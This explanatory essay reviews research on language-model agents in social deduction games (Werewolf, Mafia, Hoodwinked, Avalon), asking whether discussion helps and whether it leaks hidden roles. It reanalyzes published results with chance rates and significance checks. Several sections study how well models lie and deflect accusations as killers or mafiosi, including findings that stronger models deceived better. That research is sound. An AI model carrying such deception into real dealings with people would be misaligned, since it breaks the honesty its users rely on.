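# Does discussion help language-model agents in social deduction games, and does it give away their hidden roles?

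## How social deduction games work and what discussion can change

In a social deduction game, such as Werewolf, Mafia or Avalon, players receive secret roles and try to work out who holds which. Researchers now make large language models, the programs behind chatbots, play these games against one another. An "agent" here is a player whose statements and moves come from a language model. Two recurring questions in this research are whether agents do better when they can talk before they vote, and whether talking gives away the roles they want to hide.

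Neither question has a single answer. Words that help one team hurt the other, and which team benefits more depends on the rules, who holds private information and which model is playing. Results are hard to generalize in game research as a whole. In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) find it difficult to distinguish abilities that carry over to new settings from those specific to one game, interface or set of players.

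Most social deduction games have the same basic structure. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses six of them in its experiments. In each, four to six players form two teams, and all identities stay secret. Most members of the larger team, the majority side, know only their own role. Members of the smaller, hidden team, the minority side, often know one another. They are the werewolves, the mafia or the spies, depending on the game. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, describe Mafia as a game between an informed minority and an uninformed majority. The majority has enough votes to remove every opponent but doesn't know who they are. Players take some actions in private, such as killing at night, and others in the open, such as voting.

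Exceptions include Undercover, where no player learns which side they are on, and The Chameleon, where the lone minority player is the only one who does not know a secret word.

### One round of Werewolf

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a seven-player version of Werewolf with two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three ordinary villagers. In an example game, Karl and Lena are the werewolves, Ana is the Seer, Ben is the Doctor, and Tom, Ruth and Ivo are villagers. Karl and Lena know each other's roles, while the other five players know only their own.

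The round starts at night, when the werewolves choose to kill Tom. Ana, the Seer, may inspect one player each night to learn whether that player is a werewolf. She inspects Karl and finds that he is. Ben, the Doctor, protects one player without knowing whom the werewolves have chosen. He protects Ruth, so Tom dies. If he had protected Tom, nobody would have died.

In the morning the players learn that Tom has died, and the discussion phase begins, in which the six survivors take turns making free-text statements that everyone can read. Ana can report what she found, keep it to herself or merely cast doubt on Karl. Karl can claim to be a villager or the Seer. Each player then votes for someone or abstains, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. Another night follows. The village wins when both werewolves are out, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the surviving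 players.

Under these rules, the village can lose after one mistaken vote. If the six survivors vote out a non-werewolf on the first day, two werewolves and three others remain. Unless Ben guesses right that night, the next killing leaves two against two, and the game ends before a second vote.

### How a language model takes a seat

A language model takes in and returns text, so the experimenter has to turn the whole game into text. A separate program runs the game, tracks the true roles and calls the model whenever its player must act. Xu and colleagues give the model a plain-language list of its player number, its role, any secret actions it took at night, and every announcement, statement and vote so far. A werewolf's list also names its partner. The model returns a night action, a statement or a vote.

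*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) includes the complete prompt for Mafia, which is Werewolf with renamed roles (the werewolf is a mafioso and the Seer is a detective). The prompt contains the rules, the number of players in each role, the agent's own name and a chronological log of what that player is allowed to know. On a discussion turn, the model must begin its reply with a message in quotation marks, which the program cuts off at 200 characters, and may add its reasoning on a new line. The program treats a wrongly formatted reply as silence and replaces a wrongly formatted vote with a random one.

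Experiments differ in how they control the text each agent reads. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) runs 22 games on one program that sends each message to everybody, to one team or to a single player, so that no agent reads messages meant only for others. *AVALONBENCH* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) has each model write a running summary of the game and gives it that summary along with the current round's discussion, because the full text of a long game might exceed what the model can handle.

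All of these set-ups put the agent's secret into the prompt from which it writes its public statement, because a model, unlike a human player, has no memory of its role beyond the text in front of it. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that standard chat interfaces discard a model's hidden reasoning between turns. They also prove that no agent working from the public conversation alone can keep a fixed secret. Suppose a model hosts a game of Hangman, and the conversation so far fits two different words. A player now guesses a letter that occurs in only one of them. The correct reply depends on which word is the secret, but the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's reply, or its odds of giving each reply, must be the same too. The model therefore cannot be right for both words, and it either gives the word away or fails to stick to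 it.

Their task is harder than a social deduction game in one respect, because the model has to choose the secret itself. When the game assigns the secret role, the program can simply repeat it at every turn. A cover story also has to be stored and repeated. If the private reasoning of Karl's model includes a plan to pose as the Doctor, that plan may be lost by his next turn unless the program stores it. Huang and Xiao let their agents keep a short private note for this.

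Karl's prompt contains the words "you are a werewolf", and the model must write an innocent-sounding remark from that same prompt. The program can keep Karl's role out of Ana's prompt, but it does not filter what Karl says, so whether his remarks reveal his role depends on how well the model writes.

### What talk can do

Players can pool private evidence by talking. Ana knows about Karl and Ben knows whom he protected, but neither fact can influence Ruth's vote until somebody shares it.

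Talk can also spread false beliefs. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) notes, in setting up its Werewolf experiments, that nothing guarantees that public language is truthful. A role claim is a player's public statement, true or false, that they hold a certain role, and Karl can make one as easily as Ana can.

Discussion can also reveal a speaker's role, because what players say is evidence about them. Listeners can consider whom a player defends, what the player already seems to know, and why the player brought it up at that moment.

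According to Costa and Vicente, the mafioso must deceive, the detective must disclose information, and the villager must detect which of them is lying. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) instead distinguishes between reading other players (inferring their roles from what they say) and influencing them (changing their votes). An agent could be good at one and bad at the other. The final score is the same whether a village loses because its Seer could not persuade the villagers or because the villagers could not follow what the Seer said.

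Agents can give away two things when they speak. A role leak is a statement, or a pattern across statements, from which others can infer the speaker's hidden role. A secret leak is a statement that gives opponents information a team must protect, such as a secret word. If Lena says "we" while discussing who killed Tom, she leaks her role but no secret word. If a player in The Chameleon says the secret word, the opponent learns it, though the slip also suggests that the speaker belongs to the majority. A secret leak is usually easier to measure, because a program can search the transcript for the word. A role leak may lie in tone or emphasis, in which case a researcher has to test whether a reader can guess the role.

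The Seer often can't share useful information convincingly without revealing their role. Suppose Ana, the Seer, says only that Karl is a werewolf. Anybody could say that, including Lena, so Ruth has no reason to believe it over Karl's denial. To give the accusation weight, Ana has to say that she inspected Karl last night, but the werewolves will then hear her claim to be the Seer. *Werewolf Arena* (2024) calls this the Seer's dilemma. Naming a werewolf can speed up the elimination, but it also makes the Seer a target for the coming night, and a werewolf may respond by falsely claiming to be the Seer.

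A game log in *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023) shows how a player may claim a hidden role in order to share information. Player 1 announces, "I am the diviner. #2 is clean," using another name for the Seer. Player 2, now cleared, predicts that the werewolf will kill player 1 that night, but the werewolf kills player 2.

Telling the truth doesn't always persuade other players, either. In a sample game from Costa and Vicente, the detective names the mafioso in her first message, and the mafioso calls her claim suspiciously convenient. The villager says she leans toward believing the detective but still votes against her, so the town arrests the detective and loses.

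*Learning to Discuss Strategically* (2024), which studies a one-night version of Werewolf, treats concealment as a basic skill for every player and suggests that even the Seer benefits from it early in the discussion, to avoid drawing suspicion. But waiting to share information is risky in the seven-player game. The village may not get a second day if it votes wrongly on the first, and if the werewolves kill Ana, the Seer, at night before she speaks up, the village never learns what she knows.

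### Comparing the same game with and without talk

To isolate the effect of discussion, an experimenter runs the same game with discussion and without it (the silent condition). Both versions use the same models, seats, roles and opening deal. In the silent condition, the rules given to the agents omit the discussion phase, but the votes, other actions and win conditions stay the same. Matching the deals removes much of the luck, since some role assignments and seatings favor the village more than others.

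Removing discussion to test its effect only works if the game can still be played without it. The Chameleon can't be played this way because the players' spoken clues are moves in the game.

Comparing games with and without discussion, where possible, gives a net effect, because silence removes both Ana's report and Karl's lie. If the village wins about as often either way, talk may have done nothing, or it may have helped both teams by similar amounts. Huang and Xiao point out that in Mafia, open discussion is as available to the mafia as to the citizens looking for them, and either team may gain more from it.

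Removing discussion may also remove an agent's chance to reason. Models often reason by writing things out, so a statement such as "Lena defended Karl before anyone had accused him" both informs the other players and helps the speaker decide how to vote. Without that statement, the speaker may vote worse even if nobody else would have said anything helpful. For this reason, He and colleagues add a third version of Werewolf in which a private reasoning turn, invisible to the other players, replaces each discussion turn. Huang and Xiao use a similar private-planning turn as a control. If agents voted as well with private reasoning as with discussion, hearing from other players would account for little of discussion's benefit.

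Players have some evidence even without discussion. They see who died and usually who voted for whom. In Huang and Xiao's version of Mafia, the game publishes every vote at the start of the next day, along with the eliminated player's team. Citizens can study that record for odd alliances. But the mafia know one another and can coordinate their votes without talking, and they also choose which citizens to remove at night. Play without discussion can therefore be better or worse than random guessing. For this reason, Huang and Xiao measure the value of discussion by the difference between matched games, not by the level of play in any one condition.

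Discussion cannot influence opponents that ignore it. Light and colleagues tested agents against simple rule-based bots at Avalon, a game in which a well-informed player must stay hidden. The bots base their decisions on how many players sabotaged each mission, and ignore both the dialogue and the voting history. A language model writes lines for them to speak, but these lines have no connection to their decisions. If discussion appears useless against these bots, the reason may be that they ignore it.

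### Vote accuracy and the chance rate

Each game has only one winner, so researchers also look at individual votes. Vote accuracy is the share of the majority side's votes that fall on a member of the minority side. The measure leaves out votes by the minority, such as the werewolves, because they already know who is on their side.

Vote accuracy is hard to interpret without the chance rate, which is the accuracy that random voting would give. On the first morning of the example game, six players are alive. Ruth can vote for any of the other five, two of whom are werewolves, so a random vote finds a werewolf with probability 2/5, or 40%. In general, with *n* players alive and *m* of them on the minority side, the chance rate for a majority-side voter is *m*/(*n* − 1). A vote accuracy of 45% would be close to chance here, but well above the 25% chance rate in a game with one hidden player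 among five.

The chance rate also changes as players are eliminated. If the village votes out Karl, and Lena then kills a villager, four players remain. One of the three players each surviving villager could suspect is a werewolf, so the rate falls to 33%.

He et al. use this baseline of a uniform vote among the other living players. Huang and Xiao score the player the group eliminates, and their baseline is *m*/*n*, the minority's share of everyone alive, which is 2/6 or 33% on the first morning. The two figures are consistent, because a villager voting at random picks a werewolf two times in five and a werewolf voting at random picks its partner one time in five. Averaging over the four villagers and two werewolves gives one in three.

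Villagers can vote more accurately than chance and still eliminate one of their own. Suppose Ana votes for Karl, Ben for Lena, Ruth for Ivo and Ivo for Ruth. Two of the village's four votes are correct, a vote accuracy of 50% against a chance rate of 40%. But the two werewolves, Karl and Lena, both vote for Ruth, who is eliminated with three votes. The villagers need to vote for the same werewolf, and it is hard to agree on one without discussion.

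## Hoodwinked: players who saw the murder and players who did not

Comparing games with and without discussion gives the net effect of truth and lies. In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) tried to separate the two by grouping votes according to what the voter had seen. This early experiment used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller GPT-3 models, Ada and Curie. These models are long out of date, so the experiment's design matters more today than its exact percentages. OpenAI retired Ada and Curie in January 2024 (*GPT-4 API general availability*) and lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 (*Deprecations*).

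### How the game works

In Hoodwinked, four players are in a locked house with a hallway, a bedroom, a bathroom and a kitchen. One of them is the killer. The three innocent players search for a hidden key and can escape once someone finds it and unlocks the door. On each turn, a player picks from a numbered list of actions, such as going to the kitchen or searching the closet. The killer's list also includes killing anyone in the same room. The killer is told that witnesses will tell the others and that "Tonight, deception is your friend," so the experiment tests how well models deceive when their instructions encourage it.

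After a murder, the program adds a line naming the killer to the prompt of every player in the room. The others learn only who died. Each survivor then makes one statement of at most 50 tokens, or a few dozen words, and they all vote at the same time. A player with more votes than anyone else is banished from the house. The innocent players win by escaping or banishing the killer.

The game has no Seer. The players who happen to be in the room during the murder hold the decisive information, and the killer influences who they are by choosing when to kill.

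In one game from the paper, Lena (not the werewolf of the earlier example) kills Bryce. Sally sees the murder and Tim does not. Sally tells the others that she saw Lena kill Bryce in the hallway and asks them to vote Lena out. Lena replies that she was in the bathroom the whole time and that Sally must be framing her. Tim says he saw nothing but finds Sally's accusation fairly convincing.

Sally will vote for Lena and Lena will presumably vote for Sally, so Tim's vote decides who is banished. An eyewitness here can't banish the killer without another player's vote, however certain they are. In another of the paper's transcripts, the eyewitness makes a similar report and the killer a similar denial, but the third player believes the killer and helps banish the eyewitness. The killer then murders the third player.

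### The effect of discussion on the vote

O'Gara ran 100 games with discussion and 100 without for each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Curie, using the same model for every player in a game. With discussion, the players banished the killer in 43% of GPT-3.5 games, up from 32% without it, and in 55% of Curie games, up from 33%. O'Gara concludes that the benefits of sharing information outweigh the risk of deception.

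With only 100 games in each condition, some of these differences could be luck. A standard check divides the difference between two rates by the difference that chance typically produces. If *p* is the average of the two rates and each comes from *n* games, then

*z* = (difference between the rates) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For Curie, *p* is 0.44 and the typical chance difference is 0.070, so *z* = 0.22/0.070, or about 3.1. If discussion had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about one in 600 experiments, so the Curie result is clear. For GPT-3.5, *p* is 0.375 and the typical chance difference is 0.068, so *z* is about 1.6. Under the same assumption, such a gap would occur in about one in nine experiments, so the GPT-3.5 result could easily be chance. There is no good evidence that discussion helped Curie more than GPT-3.5, because the difference between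 the two gains is well within what chance could produce.

O'Gara did not run a private-reasoning control like the one He and colleagues used in 2026, so some of the gain may come from the speaker's own thinking.

### Eyewitnesses and non-witnesses

Innocent players who saw the murder already know who the killer is, so discussion can only mislead them on that question. Non-witnesses have no direct evidence, but they can learn from an eyewitness's report. If discussion spreads both truth and lies, non-witnesses should vote more accurately after it and eyewitnesses less accurately.

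In the paper's summary of results, O'Gara reports that non-witnesses were 22 percentage points more likely to vote for the killer after discussion. The effect on eyewitnesses depended on the model. GPT-3.5 eyewitnesses always voted for the killer, with or without discussion, while the accuracy of Curie eyewitnesses fell from 82% without discussion to 70% with it.

The evidence that discussion harmed eyewitnesses is weak. O'Gara doesn't give the number of eyewitness votes behind these percentages, but other figures in the paper allow a rough estimate. Across model pairings, killers committed about 1.4 murders per game, and about one murder in five had an eyewitness. If Curie's games were typical, 100 of them would contain about 28 witnessed murders. A drop from 82% to 70% would need nearly 100 eyewitness votes in each condition to be statistically significant.

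Curie may also have been confused rather than deceived. Without discussion, nobody had lied to its eyewitnesses and their prompt named the killer, but they still voted wrongly 18% of the time. A model that struggles to use a plain sentence in its prompt may do worse when several statements follow that sentence, whether or not the model believes them. Votes alone can't distinguish confusion from deception, but in a later benchmark built on the game Among Us, Mirakhor (2026) asks agents for their beliefs at fixed points during meetings.

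The 22-point gain for non-witnesses is harder to assess because the paper doesn't give the two accuracy rates behind it or name the model. The paper reports the gain beside Curie's 12-point drop for eyewitnesses, so the gain is probably Curie's too.

A rough calculation suggests where such a gain could come from. Suppose three players remain after a murder and the killer votes for one of the two innocent players. The innocent players can banish the killer only if both vote correctly. Without discussion, a non-witness has to guess between two people and is right half the time. Two non-witnesses will both be right a quarter of the time, and an eyewitness and a non-witness will both be right half the time. With an eyewitness present at one murder in five, the players should banish the killer in about 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30% of cases. That is close to the 32% and 33% that O'Gara observed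 in silent games.

If the non-witness always believed an eyewitness's true report, the rate would rise to 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100% = 40%. GPT-3.5's 43% is close to this. Curie's 55% is well above it, although part of the excess could be luck. If the excess is real, either Curie killed in front of witnesses more often than average, or its non-witnesses learned something from discussions in which nobody had seen the murder.

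They could have done so by comparing where everyone was. For example, a player who was alone in the kitchen would know that a killer who claims to have been there is lying. The killer may also have said something that leaked their role. O'Gara doesn't separate discussions that included an eyewitness from those that did not, so we can't distinguish these explanations from the published results.

Splitting players by whether they saw the murder also does not fully separate those who know the killer from those who don't. Prompts list the other players in the room, so a non-witness can sometimes identify the killer without any discussion. If Tim and Sally were together in the bedroom while Bryce was killed elsewhere, each of them knows that only Lena could have done it.

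### Do stronger models deceive better?

O'Gara also tested whether more advanced models make better killers. Each of the four models played the killer against innocent players run by each model, including itself, with 50 or 100 games per combination. The table gives the percentage of games in which the players banished the killer, so lower numbers are better for the killer.

| Killer's model | Against Ada | Against Curie | Against GPT-3.5 | Against GPT-4 | Average |
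|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 40% | 72% | 66% | 53% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 48% | 56% | 68% | 72% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 12% | 43% | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 25% | 28% | 43% | 26% | 31% |

Hoodwinked compares how often innocent players banished two different killers, keeping the innocent players' model the same in each comparison. Four models make six pairs of killers, and each pair was tested against four kinds of innocent player, for 24 comparisons. Players banished the more advanced killer less often in 18 of them. On average, they banished the more advanced killer in 36% of games and the less advanced one in 51%.

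GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than Ada and Curie in all 16 comparisons between the two groups. Within the groups, the more advanced killer did better in only two of eight comparisons. Players banished Curie more often than Ada in three cases out of four, and GPT-4 had a clear advantage over GPT-3.5 only when GPT-4 also ran the innocent players. O'Gara notes that GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 on most measures. The results are evidence of a large improvement in deception between two generations of models, which differed in more than general ability, but not of a steady rise as models improve.

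GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were harder to catch as killers, and the columns of the table show an equally large improvement when they played as innocents. Innocent players run by these models banished the killer in about 55% of games, compared with about 32% for Ada and Curie.

O'Gara argues that the more advanced killers succeeded because of what they said. They did move somewhat differently from weaker killers, taking more turns before the first murder in 75% of comparisons and letting more innocent players escape in 79%. But they killed in front of an eyewitness about as often (20% of murders against 21%) and committed almost the same number of murders per game (1.40 against 1.38). Their advantage appeared mainly among voters who had to rely on discussion. Non-witnesses were less likely to vote for the more advanced killer in 19 of 24 comparisons (79%), while eyewitnesses were less likely to do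 so in only 55%.

This is reasonable indirect evidence, but the moves could still matter. If one innocent player escapes before the first murder, only the killer and one other player are left to vote after the murder. If they vote for each other, the tie saves the killer without a successful lie. Since stronger killers let more players escape, some of their advantage may come from such ties. The killer is also instructed to kill everyone, so each escape is a failure, and a low banishment rate doesn't always mean the killer succeeded.

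Players could also vote for themselves. In a post introducing *Hoodwinked* on the forum LessWrong, O'Gara explains that self-votes were deliberately allowed as a basic test of whether a model understood the game, and that smaller models cast them more often. A killer that votes for itself is more likely to be banished, so some of the gap between weak and strong killers may reflect bad voting by the weak ones. But self-votes can't explain why non-witnesses voted for weak killers more often.

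A more direct test would run the same pairings of killers and innocent players without discussion. If stronger killers had no advantage in those silent games, their advantage in ordinary games would have to come from discussion. The paper reports silent games only where all the players used GPT-3.5 or all used Curie. The players banished the killer about equally often in both sets, as expected under O'Gara's explanation, but the innocent players' model changed along with the killer's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger killer.

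A later paper, *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026), studied Among Us, a video game with a similar mix of moving, killing and voting. It found that wins by the hidden killers were more strongly associated with their physical moves than with their lies.

### The same three players with newer models

Costa and Vicente's small version of Mafia nearly repeats Tim's situation with newer models. The night always ends with three survivors: a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who knows nothing. The villager's vote usually decides the game. Every game has an informed player, so the experiment avoids the shortage of eyewitnesses in *Hoodwinked*, and its 14,000 games make the estimates much more precise.

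Costa and Vicente also estimate separate scores for each model in each role. If *p* is the probability that the mafioso wins, their formula is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *v* × (*m* − *d*),

where *m* measures how well the mafioso deceives, *d* how well the detective gets the truth across, and *v* how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If the mafioso and the detective are equally good, the right-hand side is zero and each side wins half the time. The same happens if the villager can't tell good arguments from bad ones (*v* = 0), however skilled the other two are. A negative *v* describes a villager who tends to side with the weaker case.

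Larger models had no consistent advantage in these scores. As villagers, the best of the ten models, Grok 3 Mini, voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a more advanced model, did so 50.6% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. When the detective accused a mafioso, the mafioso almost always accused the detective in return, as Lena did. Costa and Vicente found that success depended on how well the mafioso did this.

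## Avalon: talking while an informant must stay hidden

An eyewitness in *Hoodwinked* has every reason to name the killer at once. In Avalon, the best-informed player on the majority side has to be more careful, because the minority side wins outright if it identifies that player.

### The rules

The five-player game has three good players (Merlin and two Servants) and two evil players (the Assassin and a Minion). Before play begins, the evil players learn who their partner is, and Merlin learns who both evil players are. The Servants know only their own role, and nobody except Merlin knows who Merlin is.

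The players then attempt up to five missions, with teams of two, three, two, three and three. A leader proposes a team, the players discuss it, and all five vote on it openly. If a majority approves, the mission goes ahead. Otherwise the next player becomes leader and proposes a team. After four rejections in a row, the fifth proposed team goes on the mission without a vote.

Each team member secretly votes to pass or fail the mission, and one fail vote ruins it. Everyone then learns the number of fail votes, but not who cast them. An evil player can pass a mission to look innocent. No players are eliminated.

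Evil wins once three missions fail. If three succeed, the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and evil still wins if the guess is correct. The Assassin knows its partner, which leaves three candidates, so a random guess succeeds one time in three.

### Winning the missions and losing the game

Players can learn a good deal without talking. For example, if a team of two fails a mission, at least one of the two is evil. In *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) built DeepRole, a program that plays five-player Avalon without using language. It keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible ways to deal the roles and rules out those that contradict the mission results. On a popular Avalon website, it outperformed human players both as a teammate and as an opponent.

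Merlin could tell the Servants who the two evil players are, but the Assassin would hear this too and could then identify Merlin. AvalonBench (Light et al., 2023) illustrates the danger with an imagined round. Players 1, 2 and 3 go on a mission, which receives one fail vote. Player 3 argues that players 1 and 2 are both evil because both approved the team, and plans a new team without them. A Servant in player 3's position would know only that at least one of the other two was evil, which would leave five possible pairs of evil players. Player 3 has picked the correct pair. Player 2, the Assassin, decides that this is too accurate for a Servant and correctly names player 3 as Merlin.

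Servants can make Merlin harder to identify by talking as though they too had secret knowledge, which gives the Assassin several plausible candidates. *InMind* (2025), which uses a six-player version, also makes protecting Merlin's identity part of the Servant's role.

The trade-off is easy to put into numbers. If *M* is the chance that good wins three missions, and *A* is the chance that the Assassin then names Merlin, good wins the game with probability

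*M* × (1 − *A*).

Suppose that without discussion, the good side wins the missions half the time (*M* = 50%) and the Assassin, who has to guess, finds Merlin one time in three. Good then wins 50% × 2/3, or 33% of games. If discussion raises *M* to 90% but lets the Assassin find Merlin two times in three, good wins 90% × 1/3, or 30%. When discussion doubles the Assassin's accuracy from one third to two thirds, it must also double *M* for good to break even.

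In theory, good players can use Merlin's knowledge without exposing Merlin. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang et al., 2023) calculates how often each side wins when good plays the best possible strategy and evil knows that strategy and responds as well as it can. Good wins 30% of five-player games without Merlin and two thirds with Merlin. Good cannot do better than two thirds, because the Assassin can always guess at random and be right a third of the time. To reach that limit, good must win the missions every time and give the Assassin no clue about who Merlin is.

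The improvement depends on what Merlin knows. In a variant that hides both evil players from him, the figure drops to 27.8%.

But this result assumes that any two players can exchange private messages. The good players then use cryptographic methods to work out a joint plan from everyone's secret information without revealing who supplied what. Carminati and colleagues note that such play would hardly resemble natural language. They leave open what the best strategy is when every message is public, as in the experiments below. The two-thirds figure is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a target for agents that communicate publicly.

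### AvalonBench: one model among rule-based players

AvalonBench tested one language model at a time in games with four rule-based players. The model played either the Assassin or a Servant. GPT-3.5 played each role with and without discussion, while Llama 2 7B, a small open model, played only with discussion.

A rule-based Servant lists every possible pair of evil players, crosses out those that the mission results exclude, and backs the team most likely to be free of evil. A rule-based Assassin fails every mission it joins and guesses Merlin at random from the good players. In the discussion phase, the leader speaks first and last and everyone else makes one statement. Light and colleagues report 30 games for each GPT-3.5 setting, 10 for each Llama 2 setting and 1,000 with only rule-based players. These were the results for the Assassin:

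| Who played the Assassin | Evil wins | By failed missions | By naming Merlin | Accuracy when guessing Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based player | 61.8% | 42.7% | 19.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-3.5, silent | 26.7% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5, with discussion | 66.7% | 0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, with discussion | 30.0% | 0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

Without discussion, the GPT-3.5 Assassin won eight of 30 games, six through failed missions and two by naming Merlin. With discussion, it won 20, all by naming Merlin. By the same check as for *Hoodwinked*, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 500 experiments.

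However, the silent Assassin guessed worse than chance. It was right in only two of the 24 games in which it reached the final guess, while random guessing among its three opponents would have been right in about eight. One possible reason is the prompt, which allowed the model to choose any player from 0 to 4, including its partner and itself. Random guessing among all five would be right only 20% of the time, and two correct guesses in 24 would then not be very unusual.

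If the silent Assassin had guessed at random among the three good players, it would have won about 20% + 80% × 1/3 = 47% of its games. So about half of the 40-point gain from discussion only made up for the silent Assassin's worse-than-chance guessing. The other half, from 47% to 67%, required some information about who Merlin was. Llama 2 guessed correctly in three of ten games, which is about what chance would give.

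Light and colleagues don't explain why sabotage disappeared. The rule-based good players ignored everything the Assassin said, so its talk can't have made them more suspicious or kept it off teams. The Assassin itself must have played differently. Perhaps it went along with the cooperative tone of the conversation and passed missions it should have failed. If so, its partner wouldn't have failed those missions either, because the rule-based Minion never fails a mission when the Assassin is on the team.

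As a Servant, GPT-3.5 won 11.1% of games in silence and 22.2% with discussion. The rule-based Servant it replaced won 38.2%. GPT-3.5's percentages don't fit 30 games, since 11.1% of 30 is 3.3 wins, but they would fit three and six wins in 27 games. With samples of about this size, a difference like this would arise by chance roughly one time in four, so there is little evidence that discussion helped the Servant win.

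The Servant's beliefs improved more clearly with discussion. The experimenters asked it how likely each player was to be good and counted any answer of 50% or more as "good." Its accuracy was 60.7% in silence and 76.0% with discussion. It rated all five players, including itself, and three of the five are good. A Servant that answered "not sure" about everybody would therefore score 60%, so GPT-3.5 had apparently deduced almost nothing in silence. With discussion, it did slightly better than the rule-based Servant, which scored 71.8%.

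Light and colleagues conclude that the model could identify players from discussion but couldn't turn that knowledge into good decisions. That may be right, but the Servant was also only one voter in five, and the other four ignored its arguments, so even perfect deductions would have had a limited effect.

Neither version of the experiment includes the full trade-off between winning missions and protecting Merlin. When the model played a Servant, the rule-based Assassin guessed at random whatever Merlin said, so careless talk couldn't help it find Merlin. The good players ignored the discussion when the model played the Assassin, so useful talk couldn't help them win missions.

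In a further 60 games, GPT-3.5 played every seat, so discussion could both help good win missions and expose Merlin. Evil won 83.3% of the games, 48.3% through failed missions and 35% by naming Merlin. Good therefore won the missions in 31 games, but the Assassin correctly named Merlin in 21 of them (68%). If the Assassin had guessed at random, good would have won about 34% of all games instead of 16.7%. Light and colleagues ran self-play only with discussion, so it's unclear whether silence would have been better for good. It might have protected Merlin but lost more missions.

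### Did the agents give Merlin away?

Light and colleagues suspect that the models "give away identity information quickly when they discuss." They infer this from the Assassin's success and the Servants' accuracy. They did not count revealing statements or ask the Assassin for its best guess during the game, so they did not test how quickly the models reveal this information.

The inference is still reasonable, because the model received no voting record in these games and mission results reveal little about which good player is Merlin. Thinking aloud by itself might have raised the Assassin's accuracy to one in three, but it guessed correctly twice that often, which suggests that it learned something from what others said.

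The Merlin in these games chose its moves by fixed rules, while a model that knew its role wrote its lines. This split doesn't seem to have much affected how much Merlin gave away, since the Assassin was right about as often in self-play, where the same agent spoke and acted.

In the published transcripts, agents also state their roles outright. In one game, the leader recommends a team and adds that "as Merlin, I can provide valuable insight and guidance." Later in the same round, the Assassin announces that it must be careful not to reveal its identity as the Assassin. In another game, several agents begin their statements with a label such as "Player 3 (Merlin)." A Servant explaining its vote afterwards refers to player 3 "as Merlin" and to player 4 "as the Assassin," so other players evidently read the labels, and an Assassin in that game would not need to infer who Merlin was.

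The evil players were no more discreet. In one round, the Assassin led and proposed a team of itself and player 1, a Servant. It praised player 1's "loyalty and dedication to the cause of Evil" and said together they could make the mission fail. Player 1 replied that it was good and wouldn't support the team. The Minion backed the Assassin's choice, which made the Minion look evil too. The other Servant pointed out that the leader had more or less confessed.

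Merlin then calls the proposal concerning because it suggests a team of evil players, but adds that player 1's denial raises suspicion. Light and colleagues praise this for exposing the leader without revealing Merlin's role. But this case was easy because the Assassin had already spoken openly for evil. Everyone at the table had grounds to object, so Merlin could object without appearing to know anything special.

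They may give Merlin too much credit in another round, where the Assassin hides its role better. Merlin says that the proposed team "seems reasonable," and they read "seems" as a discreet warning. But both Servants had just said the team "seems like a solid team composition," so nobody could have picked out Merlin's remark as a hint.

The instructions may be partly to blame for the leaks. Each agent's rules say that players should rarely reveal their true identity, but its role prompt tells it not to forget its identity and "do not pretend to be other roles throughout the game." Obeying the role prompt would prevent an evil agent from posing as a Servant, or a Servant from posing as Merlin. Some of the confessions that Light and colleagues treat as the model's mistakes may therefore have come from following the prompt. By contrast, the Avalon prompt in *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation*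 (2023) warns agents not to reveal their role casually "unless you're cheating other players." Running AvalonBench again without the line about pretending would show how much difference it made.

### Later attempts to keep Merlin hidden

A better prompt alone may not have been enough for models of that period. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the agent playing Merlin objects to a team that contains an evil player and, in doing so, says that it is Merlin, even though its prompt warned against disclosure.

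The proposed remedy, Recursive Contemplation (ReCon), separates thinking from speaking. The agent first guesses the other players' roles in private, thinks about the situation and drafts a statement. It then predicts how players on each side would take the draft, and revises both its thoughts and the statement. The other players see only the revised statement.

Wang and colleagues generated more than 2,300 statements from 20 games and asked GPT-4 to compare them in pairs. GPT-4 preferred ReCon to ordinary step-by-step reasoning on every measure, including how well a statement concealed what the player should hide. Both of ReCon's stages contributed to this result. Guessing the other players' roles without the later revision seemed to make concealment worse, presumably because the agent had more to reveal and no chance to remove it. Persuasiveness improved less than they expected because agents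 that thought first spoke more briefly and made fewer rousing appeals.

GPT-4's opinion of a statement is only a proxy for whether an Assassin can identify the speaker, which is what matters in the game. In full games, ReCon's benefit to the good side depended on how the evil side reasoned. Good won 15.0% of games when both sides used ordinary reasoning, and far more when only good used ReCon. A separate table reports a success rate of 83.3% for ReCon, apparently in games where only good used it. Most of this gain disappeared when both sides used ReCon. The reported success rates were then 19.4% for good and 70.6% for evil, which leaves 10% of the games unaccounted for.

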